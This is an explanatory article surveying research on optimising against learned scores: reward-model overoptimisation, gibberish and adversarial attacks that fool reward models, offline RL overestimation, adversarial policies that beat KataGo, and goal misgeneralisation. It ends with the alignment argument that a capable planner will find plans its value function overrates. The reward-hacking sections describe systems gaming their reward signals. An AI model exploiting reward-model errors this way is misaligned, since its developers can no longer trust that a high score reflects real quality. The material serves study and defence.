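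The selection was still worthwhile, since choosing by the true values would have gained only 3.24. Searching more would also help, as the best of a million answers would score about 6.9, of which 3.4 would be real. Selection gains less real value when the reward model is worse. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the best of 1,000 answers would score about 10.2, of which only 1.0 would be real.

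### When a single large error decides

This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose value and error each follow a standard normal distribution and add up to a score of 20. The probability density is proportional to e^(−100) if each contributes 10 and to e^(−200) if one contributes all 20, so the even split is vastly more likely. If the error instead has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous error.

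Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the real gain can then vanish. If V and X are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavy tail while the true value has a much lighter one, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In the limit, picking only answers with extremely high scores is no better than picking at random. If the tail of the error is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value of the chosen answers instead grows without bound.

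The change can appear well before the limit. Let V be standard normal again, and let the error follow Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. An answer with a score of 3 has an expected true value of about 0.9. This falls to 0.3 at a score of 10 and to 0.03 at a score of 100. The highest-scoring of ten answers has a true value of about 0.7 on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 typically scores about 27, but its true value averages only 0.12, so the larger search selects a worse answer on average.

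To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts by a chat model, and found a roughly normal distribution. Scores for random strings of tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, were harder to interpret. A direct search for high-scoring text reached only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. This is reassuring about that model, but a weak search can miss large errors. The theorems on selection also assume that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false for real reward models.

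### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Experiments had already shown that a learned score can rise while performance falls. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained programs to play nine video games without access to the game score. The programs were instead rewarded by a model that learned from comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program with access to the real score made these comparisons instead of a person, which let the researchers check the reward model against that score.

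The reward model and the player normally trained together, with new comparisons arriving throughout. To test the finished reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze those from the most successful runs and used them to train new players from scratch. The frozen models did not clearly make learning easier in any game, though finished models should have done so. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new players did much worse, because they found behaviour that greatly raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed.

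These reward models fitted their training data well and had been good enough to train successful players. Their remaining errors mattered only when a new player, learning from scratch, could reach situations that the model scored wrongly and nobody corrected the model.

### How far a score can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

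They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new policy π and the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over all answers y

This is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the original would rarely have written. Choosing the best of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d = √KL and the starting score set to zero, the gold score followed one formula for choosing the best of n and another for reinforcement learning:

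R(d) = d(α − βd)  for the best of n

R(d) = d(α − β log d)  for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

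Larger proxy models allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, α stayed the same at every proxy size while β shrank smoothly as size increased, which quickly moves the gold score's peak to a higher KL divergence. If α/β rose from 3 to 4, for example, the policy could reach 7.4 times the KL divergence before the gold score began to fall. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters had little effect on where the peak came.

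Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain these curves, because with such error the true value would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that are out of distribution for the proxy. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher even when they are far too long. Their experiment cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy, or cases where people's labels do not reflect what they want.

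Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, so its probabilities serve as an implicit score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements replacing the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true values of possible answers as independent, normally distributed numbers with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true value then cannot exceed

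σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The log term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the comparisons carry no information about any others. The best of many normally distributed numbers grows only with the square root of the logarithm of how many there are. If p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this part of the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data buys about a third more.

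Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy before the score declined. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

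### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In ordinary training, a policy starts from fluent text and may never reach a reward model's largest errors. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for these errors outside natural language. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

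The attack uses a language model whose tokens a program scrambles before the reward model receives them:

1. The attacking model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The program replaces each token with another according to a fixed table, which turns the answer into gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the gibberish.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model to raise the score.

The attacker needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients. In one version, the table is a random permutation of the vocabulary. In the other, the attacking model and the reward model have different vocabularies, and the program treats the token numbers of one as if they belonged to the other. Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 real user prompts and tested the attack on 100 others, with eight answers to each.

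| Text given to the reward model | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from a random permutation | +43.78 | 100% |

One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced fragments of several languages and repeated programming terms such as "Concat". The reward model scored this text 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

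Random tokens are as unfamiliar as text can be, yet they scored far below real answers, so being out of distribution is not enough to fool the reward model. The scrambled text also scored badly before training, with a mean of −18.15. The high scores appeared only after the search had used the reward model's outputs to find rare patterns that it overrates. Random and searched changes to images differ in the same way.

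The patterns are also quite specific. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the answers from mismatched vocabularies, even the first 1,792 tokens averaged only about +7. Restoring the last 256 raised the score above +30. A second reward model, built on Qwen instead of Llama, had the same weakness. It scored the two kinds of gibberish at +16.86 and +14.81, GPT-5's answers at +8.12 and random tokens at −7.94.

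The attack did not keep the attacking model near its starting point, and the scrambling meant that its text was not natural language from the first step, so a chatbot in ordinary training is unlikely to end up writing such text. But the experiment shows that a reward model can rank first on a test of ordinary answers and still make very large errors on other text, and that a search using only its scores can find those errors.

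Reward models also make errors on text much closer to ordinary writing. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above average and another scored as low as possible. Using this disagreement helped them find answers that were bad, rather than just unusual. They attacked three leading reward models and had human judges compare the results with better answers that the attacked model had scored lower. The attack succeeded on 100% of the samples for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. An older method, replacing words with synonyms, succeeded at most 20% of the time.

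Each model had a different weakness. Skywork's model overrated answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model overlooked nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model overrated answers without punctuation. Unlike many adversarial images, the attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models. Bukharin and colleagues also used AI judges, but suspect that such attacks can fool them too, as one judge recognised only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model as successful.

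### Designs and pictures

Engineers face the same problem when they use a network to design things. Testing a new protein, material or robot is slow, so they train a network on past tests to predict how well a design will perform, then adjust the design to raise the prediction. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, note that this easily produces designs that "fool" the network into predicting high performance. Valid designs often occupy a thin region of a high-dimensional space, and following the gradient can quickly lead outside it.

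Trabucco and colleagues compared methods on seven design tasks where they could score the finished designs. One task was to choose the body proportions of a four-legged robot. The best robot in the training data scored 0.565, but the best of 128 robots proposed by following the gradient of an ordinary predictor scored only 0.293. The same method worked well on other tasks. For short DNA sequences that had to bind to a protein, it raised the best score from 0.439 in the training data to 0.977. Optimising a learned score can therefore produce real improvements as well as false ones, and the predictor's output isn't enough to tell which.

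People can often see the effects of optimising an image generator against a learned reward model. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes training a generator to score highly on HPSv2, a network that predicts which pictures people like. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 the pictures began to degrade and became severely over-saturated. The training method contributed to this because it divides differences in score by the spread of scores within a group of pictures. When the scores are nearly the same, meaningless differences become strong training signals.

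In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one generator on several kinds of score. A human-preference score led to garish colours, and a score based on an object detector led to plain scenes centred on the objects. All the scores led to structural faults such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets.

The researchers then gave existing reward models 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such faults. The preference score ranked the picture without them higher in 53% of pairs, and the best existing model was 68% accurate, counting ties as half. The generator's reward models had a basic weakness. They could barely detect these faults, so training did little to discourage them.

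### Limiting the search

The most common remedy is a penalty for moving away from familiar outputs. Instead of the score alone, the policy maximises

E[r(y)] − λ · KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/λ). An answer that the original policy would have written e¹⁰ times less often than another, or about 22,000 times, needs a score 10λ higher to become equally likely. This makes it very expensive for the policy to write gibberish. Kwa and colleagues calculated that using the best text from their own search just 1% of the time would cost a KL divergence of 13, more than twice that of choosing the best of 1,000 answers, and add less than 0.03 to the average score.

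The KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Limiting KL divergence can also fail completely if the error has a heavy tail. With the t-distribution used above, an error above one million has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score, but produces a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 and leaves nearly all answers unchanged. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Training may not find such a policy, and capping the reward model's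 scores rules it out.

A strong penalty also prevents real improvements that the original policy would rarely have produced. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the penalty to only some of an image generator's outputs. Within each batch, it compares each picture's rank under the target score with its ranks under two other reward models, and penalises pictures that the target ranks much higher. Penalising about 10% of the pictures was enough to prevent the decline in quality. The method also updates the reference policy from time to time to keep that policy from holding the generator back.

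### Repairing the score

Combining several reward models changes the score itself. Averaging cancels errors that the models do not share, and taking the lowest score means that an answer has to score well on all of them. In Trabucco and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary predictor averaged 0.750 on a normalised scale across the seven tasks. Using the lowest prediction of an ensemble raised this to 0.829, and using the mean prediction raised it to 0.852. On the robot task, however, both kinds of ensemble produced robots worse than the best one in the training data. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, and Bukharin and colleagues report that ensembles in earlier research slowed the exploitation of reward models without preventing it.

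Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models is less useful than it sounds. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and the gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for answers from their attack. Disagreement therefore identifies extreme cases but adds noise elsewhere, which may be why He and colleagues succeeded by penalising only the most suspicious tenth of answers.

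Fresh labels correct the reward model's scores for the kinds of behaviour that optimisation is currently producing. In the Atari experiments, people or the simulated judge could mark exploitative play as bad as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. Performance still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

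Under Gao and colleagues' formula, if developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gold score should increase by β·d·log k. At the peak for a single round, the score is β·d, so dividing that distance into four rounds would multiply the score by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. These figures are predictions, not measurements, and they assume that α and β stay the same in every round, that distances add up, and that the labels are right.

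Adversarial training looks for the errors in advance. Bukharin and colleagues took about 1,000 answers from their attack, paired each with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. The best gold score in their simulated test rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that training could go on longer without going wrong. The process took about three times as much computing as usual.

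A reward model's scores can also help find its errors. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) started with a policy that gives good answers and, at each step, chose the likely next token that lowered the score most. This usually produced a good answer that scored badly. They also steered a policy trained to give bad answers toward higher scores, to find bad answers that the reward model rated well. They did this for 5% of the training pairs and added the errors they found to the data. Reward models trained on the expanded data were on average more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, and about as accurate as before on ordinary answers.

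Trabucco and colleagues use a version for design that needs no new labels. While training the predictor f, they repeatedly take designs x from the data, follow the gradient for 50 steps to get new designs x′, and minimise

½ · E[(f(x) − y)²] + α · (E[f(x′)] − E[f(x)])

where y is the measured performance and α sets the degree of caution. The first part fits the data, and the second lowers the predictions for designs that the search is likely to reach. This raised the average from 0.750 to 0.985, and it was the only method that improved on the best training example in all seven tasks. The method also limits the search, because Trabucco and colleagues stop the final optimisation after 50 steps, before it leaves the region where they have trained the predictor to be cautious.

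Developers can add a separate score for a fault that people can name. Hong and colleagues used about 200 pictures to tune the instructions of a vision-language model that looks for structural faults, and it picked the structurally sound picture with 80% accuracy. On a separate benchmark, training on the preference score alone raised the generator's realism score from 0.36 to 0.45, despite the faults that came with it. Training with the new score added raised realism to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

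All these repairs depend on which errors someone has looked for. Bukharin and colleagues stopped once their own attack no longer worked, but the history of image defences suggests that a different attack might still succeed. Their search can't find an answer that both of its reward models overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples also made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training on their gibberish as future work, so it is not yet known whether a reward model hardened against it would withstand a new search.

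## Learned value functions in reinforcement learning and Go

A value function, unlike a reward model, is trained partly on its own predictions of future reward, so an error about one situation can spread to the situations that lead to it.

### How a value function learns

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions after that. A discount factor γ, such as 0.99, makes a reward count slightly less for every step of delay. After a step from state s to state s′ with a reward of r, the program moves Q(s, a) towards

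r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over every action a′

Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the target contains an estimate. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for going through a door and nothing otherwise. The estimate for the last step rises to 1, then the estimate for the step before it rises to 0.99, and so on backwards.

Taking the maximum makes the estimates too high. If a state has ten actions that are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54. The same selection effect inflates the score of the best-scoring answer under a reward model, but bootstrapping makes it grow. The inflated value enters the target for the previous state, where taking the maximum inflates it again. If this happens in every state and the discount factor is 0.99, the inflation b satisfies b = 1.54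 + 0.99b, so it settles at 154, although every action is still worth 0.

If a program can act, it can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting less reward than predicted, and lowering the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that such errors may even help, because they lead the program to explore unfamiliar actions.

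### Learning from fixed records

In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions itself. This is useful where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, but the program cannot correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, a standard algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two DDPG programs learned at the same time from the same records, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the program learned from a million steps by a trained expert. It soon preferred actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar failures on Atari video games,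 where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced the records. (A policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions.)

Errors on unseen actions can grow without limit. Suppose that all rewards are 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network's estimate for an unseen action in the next state stays 20% higher than its estimate for the recorded action it is updating, because it represents the two similarly. Each round of updates then multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.2. After 40 rounds, an initial error of 1 has grown to nearly 1,000.

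Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. After learning from an expert's records on Hopper, a standard algorithm called SAC scored 0.7, while copying the expert's actions scored 109.0.

One remedy is to restrict the program to actions like those in the records. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a second network to propose such actions and let the value function choose among them. They proved that a simple version of this method does at least as well as the policy that produced the records when the environment has no randomness.

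Kumar and colleagues changed the value function instead. Their method minimises

α · (average Q of the program's own actions − average Q of recorded actions) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The second part is ordinary bootstrapping. The first lowers the values of actions that the program would choose and raises those of recorded actions, much as Trabucco and colleagues lowered the predictions for designs that their search was likely to reach. If the program stores a separate value for each action, the minimum is at

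Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a)/β(a) − 1)

where π(a) is how often the program would choose action a in that state and β(a) is how often it occurs in the records. Suppose the records contain action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the program would choose B 90% of the time. The estimate for B falls by 8α and the estimate for A rises by 0.89α. Weighted by the program's own choices, the average falls by 7.1α.

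This weighted average can never rise. Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough to outweigh sampling errors, the program's estimate of its performance is a lower bound on the true value. With more data, α can be smaller. On three tasks where they compared predicted and actual rewards, their method's predictions never exceeded the actual rewards, while other methods, including one that used the lowest prediction from an ensemble, tended to overestimate them.

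The pessimistic method also performed better. On a mixture of random and expert records for Hopper, it scored 110.5, while no other method scored above 11.1. On the Atari game Q\*bert, with 1% of the available records, it scored 14,012, compared with 384 for the best earlier method. With 10% of the records, however, an earlier method beat it on two of five games.

Too much pessimism can make a program underestimate, and so miss, good actions that are rare in the records. Kim and Oh (2026) reduce this underestimation in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by using several consecutive recorded steps for each update. They report better results than methods that use one step at a time.

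### Small changes to what an agent sees

In 2017, Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to attack programs that play Atari games from screen images. Small pixel changes made trained policies choose bad actions. These are ordinary adversarial examples, except that the network's output is an action instead of a label. Researchers responded with forms of adversarial training for game-playing agents. A common version adds to the loss a penalty that is high when a small change to the screen could raise another action's value above that of the best action.

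Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this makes value functions less accurate. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the value of the best action and lowering that of its closest rival, whether or not the new values are accurate. Korkmaz constructed a small example in which training overestimates the value of the best action and ranks the second-best action below the third.

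A second example shows why an accurate value function may fail the robustness test. Two actions are worth 0.005 and 0 in one state, and 0.8 and 1 in another state at a distance of 1. A linear value function that matches these values changes its preferred action within about 0.024 of the first state, so it fails the test at a budget of 0.05. A function that assigns 0.8 and 0.7 to the actions in the first state passes and still prefers the right action, but it gives that action 160 times its true value. Choosing the wrong action in the first state would lose only 0.005 in value, so this definition of robustness is stricter than good play requires.

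Korkmaz then tested trained agents on three Atari games. In a randomly chosen share of states, each agent had to take either the action that its value function ranked second or the one it ranked last. The table gives the resulting drop in score, averaged over shares ranging from none to all of the states. A drop of 0 means no loss, and 1 means a fall to the lowest possible score.

| Forced action | Training | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Freeway |
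|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked second | Ordinary | 0.191 | 0.247 | 0.302 |
| Ranked second | Robust | 0.449 | 0.414 | 0.351 |
| Ranked last | Ordinary | 0.398 | 0.393 | 0.311 |
| Ranked last | Robust | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.241 |

If an agent ranks actions correctly, taking its last choice should lower its score more than taking its second choice. This was true of the ordinary agents, although the difference in Freeway is within the measurement error. For the robust agents, taking the second choice lowered the score more in all three games. They also gave their best actions higher values than the ordinary agents did while achieving similar scores, which suggests that they overestimated those values. The supplementary material to Korkmaz's paper reports the same problems with another robust training method.

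The test is only a rough measure of the value function. Q(s, a) is the value of taking one action and then playing as well as possible, whereas the test forces an agent to deviate many times in a game. The similar scores also show that the robust agents' first choices remained good. Errors in these agents' values would matter if a program used the values to compare alternatives, for example when the best action was unavailable.

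### Beating a superhuman Go program

An attacker can exploit a program by leading it into situations that its value function misjudges, without altering the program's input. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

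KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the research, learned by playing against itself. Its network has one output that proposes moves and another, a value function, that estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. The number of visits measures how much it searches.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary network against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to that network's weights or gradients. It started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones that searched more.

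The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version without search and 95.7% of games against it with 4,096 visits per move. Against unprotected KataGo with 4,096 visits, it won 97.3% of games. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

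The adversary's strategy is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surround the ring and capture it. A person could easily prevent this by capturing the stones inside first. KataGo's value function typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring.

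The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how a novice on the team beat it convincingly. The adversary therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

People can exploit the same weakness without help from a computer. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games on an online server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. The expert beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs in this way. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, perhaps because it planned its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

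More search reduced the adversary's win rate, but slowly. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search uses the same value function to judge the positions it reaches, so more search probably helps little until it is deep enough to reach the capture itself.

### Three attempts to repair the flaw

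From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary trained in turn for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then learned to beat that version.

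The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained the transformer from scratch, because it can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

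All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The table's last column compares the adversary's total training computation with the defended program's.

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
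| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, then could not take a stone back because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. This attack does not involve rings, so training on ring positions had not prepared KataGo for it.

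The 467% figure for the vision transformer is misleading because the transformer had a short training run and the figure includes the computation used to train the original adversary, which the attack started from. The extra training for this attack took about 73% as much computation as training the transformer. Even before that extra training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to explore such positions.

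The defences made some attacks harder. The new adversary's win rate against the program from the nine-round defence fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But this defence seems to have weakened the program's play somewhat, since the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes defending against any fixed attack as quick and easy, but the program learns to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. To a person, the successful ring attacks look much alike and are equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, but in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

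*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable. The newest KataGo version they tested themselves dates from May 2024, so later versions may do better or worse.

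### What Go adds to the evidence from images

Several objections to adversarial images don't apply to the Go attacks. Every position came from legal moves, so KataGo's input was neither corrupted nor impossible. The result of the game showed that KataGo's estimate was wrong, so no one had to judge the correct answer, as they must with an image. People still recognise altered images more reliably than networks do, but KataGo is far better than people at ordinary play, so its vulnerability is hard to blame on a lack of general ability.

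Go programs should also be relatively easy to defend. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, and a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so robustness need not reduce ordinary strength. Self-play also gives a program practice against an opponent that is trying to beat it, but it still left a large error in the value function because the opponent was a copy of the program and had the same error.

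### Failure without an attacker

An agent can also fail because its surroundings change, even if nobody is searching for its mistakes. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end. The agent had kept its skill at avoiding obstacles but was using it to reach the wrong target, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

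Training the agent to resist small pixel changes would not have prevented this. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" require the same actions in every training level and in every slightly altered image of those levels, so adversarial training gives the agent no reason to learn one goal rather than the other. Moving the coin changes a few pixels by a large amount, which puts the new image far outside the usual L∞ budget.

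An agent that ignores the coin is perfectly robust to changes in the coin's pixels, because they don't affect its actions, but it could still run past the coin. To learn the intended goal, the agent has to respond to where the coin is. Training it on levels with the coin in different places would teach it to do so, but someone would first have to notice that the original levels leave the goal ambiguous.

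*Breaking Habits* (2025) reports a related failure in agents that had learned to maximise Q-values. They performed well in their training environments but poorly in changed ones. Agents that learned from the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state, did well in both. An agent's habits affect what it sees during training, so it can learn to rely on patterns that hold only while it keeps those habits. Larger batches of training data sometimes reduced the problem.

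## What follows for AI systems that pursue learned values

Many writers on AI alignment see adversarial examples as a warning against building a capable AI system that maximises a learned value function, here meaning a trained function that scores how good an outcome is. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A learned value function agrees with human judgement on nearly all ordinary cases.
2. On some cases unlike its training data, it makes large errors.
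3. A capable planner searches a very wide range of plans for those with the highest scores.
4. The planner therefore finds plans that the value function badly overrates, and carries them out.

### How well the evidence supports the argument

Learned functions often match people's judgments on ordinary cases, which makes their errors on unusual cases hard to notice. One reward model ranked first on a standard test even though it scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. The match is weaker when the training labels miss something people care about, as with reward models that could barely detect duplicated limbs in pictures. But people can see such faults in ordinary use and try to correct them.

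Nobody has proved that every learned function has large errors somewhere, and one simple network, given unlimited data, learned to separate two spheres perfectly. But in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI wrote that it knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. New attacks have since beaten the Go programs despite three kinds of defence. A developer therefore needs a specific reason to expect a value function to be an exception.

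One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubts that a robust classifier is possible for many categories people care about, such as profitable business plans. A tiny change to a plan can have a huge effect on the outcome, so the boundary between good and bad plans may be endlessly intricate. Others reply that some function from plans to profits still exists, and that the worry is that a learned approximation of it could be right about every normal plan but wrong about an artificial one built to exploit the approximation's errors. If the boundary is that intricate, the approximation will have more errors, and people will find them harder to recognise.

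Whether a system searches for high scores depends on its design. A language model trained only to imitate human text does not search for them, while the Go program KataGo does so by comparing future positions before each move. Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores during training, even if the finished model never plans ahead.

A larger search is more likely to turn up rare errors. Suppose a value function badly overrates one plan in a billion. Someone who tests it on a million random plans has a 99.9% chance of finding no such error, while a planner that considers a trillion random plans will come across about a thousand overrated ones. A search that uses the scores to decide where to look next may need far fewer attempts to find one.

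Developers also have commercial reasons to want a wide search. As another commenter on the essay points out, a plan that scores as a brilliant, unconventional solution may look to the programmer like an exploit of the learned score. Customers want brilliant, unconventional solutions, and nobody can list in advance all the conventions a system should respect.

Even if all three premises are true, the planner might not choose an overrated plan. Someone attacking an image classifier searches for mistakes, but a planner searches for high scores, which excellent plans can also have. Overrated plans win only if their scoring errors are large compared with the real differences between plans. This varied in the design experiments, where following a predictor's gradient produced better DNA sequences but worse robots. An overrated plan may also be useless rather than harmful, like an over-saturated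 picture that people throw away. The argument for catastrophe must also assume that the system can do serious harm before anyone corrects it.

### The 2018 exchange about "squiggles"

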